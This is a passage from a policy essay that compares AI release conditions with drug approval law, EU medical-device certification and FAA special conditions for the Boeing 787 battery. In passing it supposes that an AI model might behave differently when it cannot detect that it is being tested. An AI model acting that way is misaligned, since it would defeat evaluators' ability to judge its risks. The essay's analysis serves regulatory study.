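Companies may hesitate to report if officials can use the report to punish them. The committee therefore recommends "limited-use protections", which would stop regulators from basing penalties on information that companies have to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence. Such protection could help in cases like New York's, where employers had reason to fear that a published audit would become evidence against them. But regulators might then know about a serious breach and struggle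 to prove it without the company's report. The government did not mention the protections in its November announcement, but it has accepted a separate recommendation to explore them.

That recommendation was one of 18 from a rapid review of the break-in. The review also proposed changes to criminal law, including an offence for a company that creates a model and fails to take reasonable steps to stop it from doing harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). Such an offence could apply to an unreleased model, and perhaps to a developer that does no business in Australia and so has no market access to lose. Prosecutors would find it much harder to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the country. A court would also have to decide what steps were reasonable, but it could judge them against a particular break-in instead of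 every danger a model might pose.

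## Drugs: a legal test written in 1962 and defined in 1970

Since 1938, American companies have had to submit evidence that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Since 1962 they have also had to show that it works, with evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Congress did not say what makes an investigation adequate. The FDA decided applications for almost seven years before it published a definition. A court blocked that first attempt, and the definition that lasted dates from May 1970.

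A law that told AI developers to show "adequate protection" would put its regulator in much the same position as the FDA in 1962.

### From evidence of safety to evidence of effect

Before 1938 the government could act against a drug only after it went on sale, and often could not act even then. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes the case of Banbar, a diabetes remedy made from milk sugar and a plant called horsetail. When the FDA accused the seller of fraud, he produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The seller still won, because the law prohibited false claims only if he had intended to defraud people.

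In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid. It had not tested the mixture on animals or people, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded with the 1938 Act, which required companies to submit "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show that a drug was safe. The FDA had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180. If it did not respond in time, the company could start selling the drug, as a developer could with its product under the American AI Security Act.

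Officials could keep an application from taking effect at the deadline by asking for more data. FDA's *Part III*, another official history, reports 13,000 applications by 1962. Of these, 9,457 took effect, according to the Supreme Court's 1973 opinion in *Weinberger v. Hynson*.

The evidence in these applications was often poor. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief lawyer, recalled that companies gave samples to doctors and got back letters like "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market, but its distributor had already sent samples to thousands of American doctors. Congress passed the 1962 amendments almost immediately.

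The *Drug Amendments of 1962* required the FDA to refuse any drug that lacked "substantial evidence" that it has the effect its label claims. This evidence had to come from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, and allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug works. The FDA now had 180 days to approve a drug or offer the company a hearing, but a drug no longer went on the market by default if the FDA missed the deadline.

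"Substantial evidence" is a fairly low standard. Junod points out that Congress could have asked for the more demanding "preponderance of evidence". The law was strict about the kind of study it required. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, says in an FDA article that this requirement "changed all of medical science".

### How the FDA decided without a definition

After 1962, companies were more or less "on their own", according to Junod. Their main guidance was a letter from the FDA explaining why it had rejected their drug. Officials deliberately gave little advice because they worried that they could not judge a drug neutrally after helping to design its trials. Witnesses had told Congress that a well-controlled study needed at least a control group, random assignment of patients and uniform criteria for judging the results, but none of this was in the statute.

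The FDA's practice was uneven. In July 1969 an internal study group wrote in a draft report that requirements varied among divisions of its Bureau of Medicine and that companies were confused about them. The report became evidence in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association v. Finch* (1970), in the federal district court in Delaware. The court found that the FDA had been more lenient about drugs from before 1962. The agency's advertising rules allowed companies to rely on well-documented experience with patients, and officials had told the industry in 1963 and 1964 that they would consider such experience as evidence of effectiveness.

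The FDA could justify some leniency towards older drugs because doctors had used them for years. Different requirements between divisions for new drugs are harder to justify. A company's chances of approval could depend on which division reviewed its application, just as Chinese AI companies reported different procedures in different provinces.

### The review of older drugs

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared for safety alone since 1938. About 4,000 of them were still on sale. Congress gave manufacturers two years to find evidence that these drugs worked, which the FDA then had to check. The agency was already busy with new applications, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, to review the evidence.

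The Academy set up 30 panels of six experts each, according to the Delaware court's later ruling in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970). Over two years they judged about 16,500 claims, or 550 per panel. They gave each claim one of six ratings:

- effective
- probably effective, where the panel wanted more evidence
- possibly effective, where there was little evidence
- ineffective
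- "effective, but", mostly for drugs that worked but had been overtaken by better or safer ones
- ineffective as a fixed combination, for products that mixed several drugs without good reason.

The panels rated only about 7% of the drugs ineffective or ineffective as fixed combinations, but they found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence. They found only 434 drugs, about one in nine, effective for every use on their labels. The percentages for drugs and claims differ so much because the average drug had about four claims, and because a claim rated "probably effective" still fell short of the legal test. A missing trial doesn't prove that a drug is useless, so the 70% shows how little companies had tested rather than how many treatments failed.

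The ratings gave the FDA options besides approving or banning a drug. It generally allowed manufacturers 12 months to find better evidence for a "probably effective" claim and six for a "possibly effective" one, and granted some extensions. A government that introduced an AI release condition would also have to decide what to do about models already on sale. It could set similar deadlines rather than exempt them all or withdraw them all at once.

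### What the 1970 rule required

The FDA wrote its definition because it was having trouble removing drugs that the panels had rejected. When it tried to ban two groups of combination antibiotics in 1969, courts stopped it until it had ruled on the manufacturers' objections. It also might have had to hold a formal hearing on every drug it wanted to withdraw. In September 1969 it published a rule that defined an adequate study and denied a hearing to any company that could not offer such a study.

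The Delaware court blocked this rule in January 1970. The FDA had called it an interpretation of the statute, which would not have required public consultation. The court ruled that companies should have had a chance to comment, because the rule put more than 2,000 products at risk and narrowed the kinds of evidence the agency had accepted. The FDA then took public comments and reissued the rule in May.

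Under the 1970 rule, a study needed:

- a clear statement of its objectives
- a method of choosing suitable patients and assigning them to comparable groups in a way that minimised bias
- an explanation of how the researchers observed and recorded results, and how they limited bias by patients and observers
- a comparison with no treatment, an inactive placebo, another effective treatment, or the known course of the disease in earlier patients
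- a summary of the analysis, including any statistical methods
- a drug of standard identity, strength, quality, purity and dosage form.

Uncontrolled studies could support other evidence but could not justify approval alone. The FDA would ignore isolated case reports. The director of its Bureau of Drugs could waive a requirement for a particular study if a petitioner showed why the requirement did not fit that study and what would replace it.

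The rule mainly sets out how to test a drug. It does not set how many patients a study needs or how much they must improve, and each company still chooses what to measure. The FDA could therefore use the same rule for antibiotics and heart drugs, but officials still had to judge whether a result was good enough.

The panels influenced the rule less directly than a reader might assume from the dates. Junod says the review gave officials an invaluable education in clinical trials, and the Academy's final report showed the need for better trials, since it found "little convincing scientific evidence" for many uses of respected drugs. But the panels had relied partly on their members' "informed judgment and experience", which the rule did not accept as proof. The manufacturers complained that the FDA could now ban even a drug that a panel had rated effective. The rule's text attributes its principles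 to the scientific community, which had developed them over many years.

### Why the companies lost in court

Upjohn had the most to lose. It sold seven of the combination antibiotics, including Panalba, and together they brought in more than $30 million a year, over 12% of its pharmaceutical sales. The company argued that 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed its Panalba products, that patients had received 750 million doses of them, and that 54 documents supported its claims for the seven drugs. It also wanted a full hearing where it could cross-examine the Academy's experts.

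In *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for the FDA and upheld the September 1969 version of the definition as a correct reading of the statute. It also held that sales and popularity with doctors were not substantial evidence on their own. The FDA had found only three partly controlled studies among the company's documents, all flawed. The court saw no need for a hearing, because cross-examination could not turn these into good studies. It declined to follow the Delaware court on public consultation, since Upjohn itself had received ample notice.

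Upjohn still gained from the delay. The FDA announced in December 1968 that it agreed with the panels, but the company kept selling the drugs until the court ruled in early 1970. At its usual rate of sales, those 14 months brought in about $35 million. Anthropic, by contrast, lost its sales at once under the Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 and had no chance to argue first.

In *Richardson*, the manufacturers challenged the reissued rule, disputing whether the FDA could set criteria for drugs already on the market and whether it was fair to deny hearings to companies without adequate studies. The judge who had blocked the first version in January upheld the second in October. The FDA had corrected its procedural error, and the history of the 1962 law supported its strict interpretation of what evidence Congress wanted.

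The Supreme Court settled the question in *Weinberger v. Hynson*. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning sold Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour and other conditions. Its evidence included references to medical literature, an unpublished study and a sample letter of praise. The company argued that doctors generally recognised Lutrexin as effective, so it was not legally a "new drug" and did not need approval. The Court held that general recognition requires adequate studies. Otherwise a company could have avoided the test by relying on the opinions that Congress had refused to accept as evidence.

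The Court accepted the FDA's definition because the definition expressed established scientific principles, which the companies did not dispute, and because Congress had deliberately moved away from relying on doctors' impressions. The Court also accepted that the agency could not hold thousands of pointless hearings. But Hynson won a hearing because most of the justices thought it had submitted enough evidence to deserve one.

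The opinion on FindLaw distinguishes precise requirements from those that call for judgment. If a rule requires a summary of the statistical methods, an official can see from the documents whether a company has supplied one, and can refuse a hearing if it hasn't. If a rule requires "suitable" patients, the company may be entitled to argue that its patients were suitable. Anyone drafting a standard should therefore expect regulators to enforce precise requirements faster.

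The Court also considered fairness between competitors. By 1969 there were an estimated five similar or identical drugs for every one with an approved application. If the FDA had to sue each manufacturer separately, one company might lose its product months before its rivals lost theirs. The Court therefore let the agency settle the status of similar drugs as a group, provided every manufacturer had a chance to be heard. If Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, a comparable procedure for AI would have required the Commerce Department to decide about both models when it restricted Fable 5.

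### How evenly the FDA applies the test

According to Junod, the FDA had rejected dozens of requests for hearings by the end of 1971 and granted none. The agency was consistent, but it may have applied the rule too strictly, as the Supreme Court's decision to give Hynson a hearing suggests.

The evidence behind new drug approvals has varied much more. Downing, Aminawung and colleagues (2014) examined the 448 pivotal trials, the ones that serve as the basis for approval, for all 188 novel drugs the FDA approved from 2005 to 2012, covering 206 uses. Rice (2014) reports in *Clinical evidence in FDA drug approvals varies widely, study finds* that 37% of the approvals rested on a single trial, 38% on two and 25% on three or more.

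Many trials also measured a surrogate, a substitute such as blood pressure or tumour size, instead of whether patients lived longer or felt better. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* reports that 49% of pivotal trials did this from 2002 to 2012. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper, but some poorly predict what happens to patients. METR's time horizon has a similar weakness as a measure of danger.

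A follow-up, *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, compared three periods:

| Share of approved uses | 1995–1997 | 2005–2007 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by at least two pivotal trials | 80.6% | 60.3% | 52.8% |
| Supported only by trials in which all patients got the drug | 4.0% | 12.7% | 17.0% |
| Supported by at least one trial of six months | 25.8% | 34.9% | 46.2% |

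The number of trials fell, but more approvals included a long one, so the evidence did not simply get weaker.

People usually defend this variation by pointing out that diseases differ. If a cancer kills almost everyone within months, a company can compare its patients with earlier ones, and it may be unethical to give anyone a placebo. The 1970 rule already allowed such comparisons for diseases with a high and predictable death rate. A rare disease may have too few patients for two trials. Neither reason applies to a drug for mild headaches.

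The data partly support this defence. Pink Sheet's *Indication Matters* reports that the strength of the evidence in Downing's study varied with the type of disease, its rarity and the expected length of treatment, and that cancer drugs seemed to benefit most from flexibility. Mitra-Majumdar, Gunter and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*, found the same pattern among the 49 drugs the FDA approved in 2020. Surrogates and comparisons with earlier patients were much more common for cancer drugs than for other drugs.

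These averages cannot show whether the FDA treats two similar drugs alike. The number of trials may have fallen because the agency relaxed its standard, or because companies developed more drugs for cancer and rare diseases. Researchers would have to compare drugs for the same disease to tell which. Downing and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, a system for telling people how good the evidence behind each approval is. The Academy's panels did something similar in the 1960s with their six ratings.

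### One trial or two

The 1962 law refers to "investigations" in the plural, which the FDA long took to mean at least two. A calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 are useful. Suppose also that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck, and a useful one has a 90% chance.

If the FDA requires one successful trial, about 90 useful drugs and 22 or 23 useless ones will pass, so one approved drug in five will be useless. If it requires two successes out of two, about 81 useful drugs will pass and probably no useless ones, since each useless drug has only one chance in 1,600 of passing both. The second trial stops more than 20 useless drugs, but it also blocks nine more useful ones and takes time and money. The balance would change if most of the drugs that reached this stage were useful, or if other evidence could replace the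 second trial.

Congress allowed such a replacement in 1997, when it let the FDA accept one adequate trial together with confirmatory evidence. In September 2025 the FDA announced a process for very rare genetic diseases in which one trial, even without a separate control group, can be enough if strong evidence of another kind supports it. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, and his colleague Vinay Prasad wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default for new drugs generally.

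The law has used the phrase "adequate and well-controlled investigations" since 1962, but the amount of evidence needed to meet it has changed considerably. This let the FDA adapt without waiting for Congress. It also means that two companies could face different requirements under the same wording, depending on the year they applied.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The 1970 rule defined what counts as evidence that a drug works, but not how safe a drug must be, which is what AI release conditions mostly address. For safety, the 1962 law kept the 1938 wording about all reasonably applicable tests, so officials still had to judge what was reasonable. The drug case is therefore a better precedent for specifying how to run a study than for setting an acceptable level of risk.

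A drug also has a fixed composition. The rule required a standard product because a trial of one pill provides little evidence about a different one. AI developers often change their models, filters and harnesses, and a new harness alone can raise a model's score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. A regulator could require developers to submit an exact version with all its safeguards, but it would then have to decide which later changes need a new test.

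Drug trials also depend on a defined use. A trial tests whether a drug works for the disease and at the dose named on its label. A general-purpose model may write a poem for one user and attack a computer network for another. Regulators can narrow an evaluation to particular dangers, as the American AI Security Act does, but they can't list every use in which those dangers might arise.

Congress could require drug companies to do well-controlled studies in 1962 because the best researchers were already doing them. In a British trial published in 1948, researchers randomly chose which tuberculosis patients received the antibiotic streptomycin. But such studies were far from universal. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group, and another told Congress that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find".

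AI evaluators have no equally accepted method for most of the dangers that worry governments. They could use controlled trials for some questions. For example, they could give one group of volunteers a model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one. Such a trial would measure how much a model helps people, but not what the model might do on its own or whether it would behave the same way when it could not detect that it was being tested.

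## Medical devices in Europe: private evaluators applying a broad legal test

The FDA decides for itself whether a drug may go on sale. For medical devices such as hip implants and pacemakers, the EU leaves most of this work to notified bodies, the private organisations that will also assess some AI systems under the AI Act. A manufacturer chooses a notified body and pays it to check the device. If the body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can sell the device throughout the EU.

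In 2010 French officials found that a manufacturer had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone, although a notified body had been visiting the company for years. The EU then supervised notified bodies more closely and tightened the rules for devices. Soon there were too few notified bodies to do the work, and legislators repeatedly postponed their own deadlines.

### How a device got its certificate

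Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, a device had to give patients "a high level of protection" and perform as its manufacturer claimed. For the riskiest devices, one common route to a certificate worked like this:

1. The manufacturer applied to a notified body of its choice.
2. The body visited the factory and audited the quality system, the company's written procedures for design, production and inspection.
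3. The body examined a dossier that described the design, manufacture and performance of the device. It could ask for more tests.
4. If the device met the requirements, the body issued a certificate.
5. The body then inspected the manufacturer periodically and could arrive unannounced. If the manufacturer no longer met the requirements and did not correct the fault, the body had to restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

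The notified body therefore spent much of its time on procedures and documents. A certificate was good evidence about the device described in the dossier, but weaker evidence about the devices that were actually manufactured. AI evaluators have the same problem if a developer gives them a different version of a model from the one it gives customers.

### Why a company could look for a lenient evaluator

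Two honest notified bodies could disagree about what "a high level of protection" required of a hip implant. A manufacturer could then choose the less demanding one, and a body known to be strict could lose clients. AI evaluators who rely on developers for access face similar pressure.

Free choice of evaluator would do less damage with a precise standard, because the bodies could compete on price and speed but not on how they read the law. With a broad test, even a few lenient bodies can let unsafe devices onto the market. Suppose each body has a 10% chance of passing a particular unsafe device, independently of the others. If officials assigned the body, the device would reach the market 10% of the time. If the manufacturer could try five bodies in turn, it would get a certificate 41% of the time, and with 14 bodies 77% of the time. Real bodies are not independent, since a fault that is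 obvious to one is probably obvious to others, and this would lower the manufacturer's chances. But the manufacturer could improve them by asking around before choosing a body.

National governments also had little reason to be strict with notified bodies. Each member state authorised and supervised its own, which earned fees from manufacturers in other countries, while the patients at risk could live anywhere in the EU.

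### The PIP breast implants

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), whose implants many thousands of women received, had hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

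Announced visits make this kind of fraud easy to hide, because the company knows when to have the right materials and documents ready. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had PIP implants fitted in Germany in December 2008, argued that the company's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using an approved silicone. If she was right, an inspector could have discovered the fraud without testing the implants.

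The EU had meanwhile moved breast implants into its highest risk class and required those already on sale to be reassessed by March 2004. For devices in that class, a notified body also has to examine the design dossier. But if the dossier describes approved silicone, the notified body cannot tell from it that the factory is using something else.

### What the Court of Justice required of notified bodies

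Schmitt had her implants removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that certification did not serve to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough unless someone suspected improper production. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the directive required.

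In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records, though the directive allowed them to. The Court rejected an argument by some of the parties that bodies were free to decide whether to use these powers at all. It said a notified body had to act with "all due diligence". If the body had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand, because otherwise its duty to withdraw bad certificates would be "a dead letter".

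This was a reasonable reading of the directive, but it left a gap, because a body that never examines a manufacturer's records is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to investigate. A competing body that checks more closely takes on extra work and may lose a client. Legislators could have closed the gap by requiring some surprise inspections even without suspicion, as they later did.

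The Court also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices. But it left each country's law to determine when a careless body has to compensate patients. The directive required bodies to carry liability insurance, but the Court did not think this gave patients a right to compensation. Women with the same implants could therefore be compensated in one country but not in another, and a notified body could not easily predict how much a careless inspection might cost it.

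### A hip implant that did not exist

In 2012 reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph tested the system by trying to get a certificate for a fictitious hip implant. They based it on an all-metal hip that its manufacturer had recalled on safety grounds in 2010. Posing as representatives of a Chinese company, they approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies that existed at the time.

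Undercover reporters received provisional approval in Slovakia and later in the Czech Republic, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. One representative told them that his organisation was on the side of manufacturers, not patients. The organisation also varied its fee according to whether the product passed, which gave it a direct financial interest in the result. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a meeting in Seoul where the reporters discussed a European licence with an organisation that offered to certify medical products. Two bodies in Turkey offered to relax requirements to speed up approval, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*.

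How the other bodies behaved is less clear. According to Mesh Medical Device News Desk, the investigators found that many bodies advertised themselves as cheap and fast, and concluded that most were reluctant to demand clinical data. But a body that promises speed in a sales meeting might still reject the device when it reads the dossier. SGS, one of the companies involved, made this argument to the Telegraph, saying that its technical review would have caught the problem with an all-metal hip and that it would have refused the certificate.

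SGS's reply is plausible for SGS, but it doesn't show that the system worked. A certificate from any notified body is valid across the EU, so a manufacturer of a dangerous hip implant needs only one body to approve it. The investigation is strong evidence that a manufacturer looking for a lenient body in 2012 could find one.

The reporters' test is poor evidence of how often notified bodies approved faulty devices. The reporters set out to find weak evaluators and did not take a random sample. Most of the 14 bodies they approached never judged a full application, so dividing the number of approvals by 14 does not give a failure rate. The approvals were also provisional, and a later check might have stopped the sale. A single fake product also could not show how many real devices were unsafe, or how many safe ones the bodies had wrongly held back. To estimate those rates, a regulator would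 have to send the same set of dossiers, some sound and some faulty, to a random selection of notified bodies and compare their decisions.

### Closer supervision and the 2017 Regulation

The EU first tightened oversight of the evaluators, known as notified bodies. The European Commission had found that they interpreted the rules on audits differently, and in 2013 it recommended benchmarks for assessments and unannounced visits. Officials from the Commission and other member states also began to join national authorities' audits of notified bodies, which made it harder for a government to protect a lenient body in its own country. Some bodies lost their authorisation or gave it up, and the total number fell.

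In 2017 the EU replaced the directive with the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021. It sets stricter requirements for notified bodies and requires manufacturers to provide more clinical evidence and monitor devices more closely after sale. A manufacturer must tell a new notified body if another has already refused the device, so it can no longer try one after another without revealing earlier refusals.

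The Regulation also requires at least one unannounced audit every five years. If each surprise visit had an even chance of exposing a fraud like PIP's, two visits in ten years would expose it 75% of the time, and annual visits over the same period would expose it more than 99.9% of the time. TÜV Rheinland made no surprise visits to PIP, so even the Regulation's minimum is a large improvement.

Manufacturers still choose and pay their evaluators. Prescrire, a French journal on medicines, criticised the Commission for keeping notified bodies after PIP, because the journal considered their conflicts of interest disqualifying. It also objected that manufacturers of high-risk devices had to show only "performance", meaning that a device meets its technical specifications. They did not have to show that the device helps patients, which American law requires for drugs.

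Some evidence suggests that the stricter system made devices safer. An evaluation in 2024 and 2025 found that the new rules had strengthened safety and performance, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro*. This evidence is weaker than a direct test. An undercover investigation like the one in 2012 would show whether a manufacturer can still find a lenient body, but not whether patients are better off.

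### The queue

The same evaluation found high and often disproportionate costs, and the evidence for this half of the finding is stronger. Certification can take 13 to 18 months, according to Rzeczpospolita's *UE chce uprościć przepisy o wyrobach medycznych*. Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up* attributes the backlog mainly to notified bodies' limited capacity, strict new rules that came without clear guidance, and the lack of an exemption for devices already on sale.

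A queue can form quickly even if manufacturers submit no more applications than before. As an invented example, suppose 80 notified bodies can each handle 100 applications a year, or 8,000 in total, and manufacturers submit 6,000. Then a quarter of the bodies leave, and stricter rules make each application take 50% longer. The remaining 60 bodies can handle only 4,000 a year. After two years, 4,000 applications are waiting, which is a full year's work. In practice, manufacturers had to submit more than before, because older devices also needed new certificates.

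Legislators extended the transitional periods several times because of the bottlenecks, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. In 2023 they moved the deadline for manufacturers of many older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. The extension kept useful products in hospitals, but it also let devices stay on sale longer with certificates from the old system. The EU had raised its standard partly because it no longer trusted those certificates.

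Some manufacturers withdrew devices rather than wait. Andreas Glück, a member of the European Parliament, says that many devices have disappeared from the market, often because of bureaucracy rather than safety problems, though he gives no count. The delay probably hurts small companies most, since they have fewer other products to sell in the meantime. About 90% of Europe's more than 38,000 medical technology companies are small or medium-sized.

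A shortage of evaluators may give them less reason to be lenient, because a notified body with a long waiting list can easily replace a client that leaves. But it can also raise its fees or turn away small manufacturers with complicated products.

The EU could have shortened the queue by building up capacity before putting old devices through the new procedure, by starting with the riskiest devices, or by setting each device's deadline according to the evidence for it, as the FDA did for older drugs.

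### The reform proposals of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed another revision. Its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025) would shorten the maximum assessment time to about 110 days and free notified bodies from many routine checks.

| | 2017 Regulation | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Expires after at most five years | No fixed expiry, but periodic reviews based on risk |
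| Routine audits | At least once a year | Once every two years if there are no warning signs |
| Remote audits | Only as an exception, during the pandemic | Allowed routinely |
| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | When safety data justify them or an authority asks |

Fewer routine checks make sense for products with a stable design and a long record, and would let notified bodies spend more time on new and high-risk devices. Oliver Várhelyi, the EU's health commissioner, complains that even a screwdriver for fitting a pacemaker can fall into the same class as the pacemaker.

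The proposed change to the rules on unannounced audits is harder to defend. According to AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*, inspectors would generally arrive without warning only if monitoring data gave them a reason or an authority asked them to. This is close to the old directive, under which TÜV Rheinland had no duty to make surprise visits to PIP without evidence. Inspectors would have better data now, because manufacturers must monitor their devices more closely after sale. But some of that data comes from the manufacturer, and a company that lies about the silicone it uses may also hide complaints. A few random visits would cost little and would not depend on anyone noticing a problem first.

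The proposal would also strengthen some oversight. AboutPharma reports that it would extend extra scrutiny, now linked to certain high-risk devices, to any device about which the Commission or a group of national experts has well-founded concerns. A European Parliament summary mentions more resources for stronger oversight of notified bodies. Four days earlier, the Commission published draft rules on notified bodies' procedures, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026). Várhelyi still describes certification as unpredictable (Calea Europeană's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate*), which suggests that closer supervision has not made the bodies consistent.

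Yeo (2026) reports in *EU Notified Bodies Say MDR/IVDR Proposals Would Carry Increased Risk* that notified bodies say the proposals would increase the risk to public health. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, also warns that fewer independent checks could endanger patients. Both would lose business if manufacturers needed fewer audits, while manufacturers would save money. Notified bodies and the TÜV-Verband may still be right about surprise visits, but their financial interest is a reason to look for evidence from people whom neither side pays.

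The reform was not yet law in early December 2026. In July, the member of the European Parliament responsible for it published a draft report with more than 130 amendments (Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?*). The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on December 3 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The full Parliament was due to vote at its December 14–17 session and could then start negotiating with the member states (Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*).

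The committee wants to exempt some product updates from a full reassessment, which would help with safety fixes of the kind that could be delayed under the AI Act. It also wants notified bodies to adopt common templates and rely more on earlier assessments and audits, including those from other member states. Common templates would make it easier to compare how strict the bodies are. Reusing earlier work would shorten the queue, but if the first body had been too lenient, the next one would be more likely to repeat its mistake.

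## Aircraft: a standard written for one design, and the Boeing 787 battery

European notified bodies apply one broad legal test to thousands of different devices. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner's design before airlines can use it, can instead write a requirement for a single design. It did so in 2007 for the lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787. The requirement covered the danger that later mattered most, but the tests Boeing and the FAA relied on missed it. Two of the batteries failed nine days apart in January 2013.

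### How a special condition works

Safety rules for aircraft reflect the technology that officials knew when they wrote them. The general rules on aircraft batteries dated from 1965. The FAA added rules for nickel-cadmium batteries in 1977 and 1978, after fires and failures in small aircraft. None of these rules dealt adequately with lithium-ion batteries.

Under section 21.16 of its regulations, the FAA writes special conditions when a new or unusual feature of an aircraft makes the existing standards inadequate (FAA, 2014). These conditions must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing standards. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final text, which the manufacturer must obey like any other rule. The FAA's *What is a special condition?* (2023) defines a special condition as a regulation for "a particular aircraft design", so it does not bind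 other manufacturers.

The FAA could instead have refused to certify the 787 until it had a general rule for lithium-ion batteries, which might have kept a safe aircraft on the ground for years. Or it could have waived the old battery rules and let the aircraft fly without protection against the new dangers. A special condition avoids both errors if officials can identify the dangers in advance. FAA rules also let a manufacturer depart from an existing requirement if other features compensate, but that is little help when no requirement addresses the danger.

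Like the FAA's conditions for the 787, the Commerce Department's letter about Claude Fable 5 imposed a requirement on one company's product. But the letter was private and took effect immediately, whereas the FAA published its proposal and explained its reasons before the 787 went into service. The FAA had also adopted similar conditions for the Airbus A380 in December 2006, so outsiders could compare how it treated Boeing and Boeing's main competitor.

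The procedure is slow. Boeing told the FAA about the batteries in September 2004, and the conditions took effect in November 2007. This did not delay the 787, which the FAA certified only in 2011. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months could not wait three years for each set of conditions.

### The nine conditions for the 787

The 787 carries two batteries of the same model, with eight cells each. One starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, and the other powers selected equipment. The main danger is thermal runaway, in which a cell's temperature and pressure keep rising out of control. The cells also contain a flammable liquid. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) required the following:

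1. Cells must stay at safe temperatures and pressures during charging and discharging, and during all but extremely unlikely failures of the charging or monitoring system.
2. The design must "preclude" self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure.
3. Explosive or toxic gases must not build up to hazardous amounts in the aircraft.
4. The installation must meet the existing fire rules for flammable fluids.
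5. Escaping corrosive fluids or gases must not damage nearby parts badly enough to cause a major failure.
6. Heat from a short circuit in the battery or in an individual cell must not endanger the structure or essential systems.
7. The charging system must prevent overcharging and disconnect the battery automatically if it overheats or fails.
8. The crew must get a warning if a battery needed for safe flight has too little charge.
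9. Maintenance instructions must cover capacity checks and the storage of spare batteries.

Only the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, commented. It asked the FAA to ensure that gases could not enter the cabin and that the crew could put out a battery fire. The FAA replied that the conditions already limited gases to safe amounts and were meant to prevent fires, and it left them unchanged.

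The numerical limits came from general requirements for aircraft systems, not from the conditions, as *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) explains. That report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes. A failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people must happen less than once in 10 million flight hours on average. For a failure that could destroy the aircraft, the limit is once in a billion flight hours.

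The FAA therefore had a metric and thresholds, which AI regulators mostly lack. But it still had to agree with Boeing on how to show that a new kind of battery met the thresholds, because nobody can fly a billion test hours.

### The tests and the people who checked them

Boeing hired the French company Thales to design the system that included the batteries, and Thales hired the Japanese company GS Yuasa to make them. In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged prototype battery to cause an internal short circuit. Smoke came out of that cell, and its neighbours warmed up but did not burst open and release their contents. Boeing concluded that an internal short circuit would affect only one cell and would not start a fire.

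Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a battery fire, which made the battery easier to certify. It classed venting with fire as catastrophic, with a limit of one event in a billion flight hours, and venting without fire as hazardous, with a limit of one in 10 million. It therefore applied the stricter limit to overcharging and the other, 100 times looser, to internal short circuits.

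The nail test was part of development, and the FAA had not required it. To show that the battery met its specification, GS Yuasa short-circuited it from outside, overcharged it for 25 hours, discharged it to zero volts and stored it at 85 °C for 18 hours. None of these tests put a cell into thermal runaway, so they could not show whether runaway would spread.

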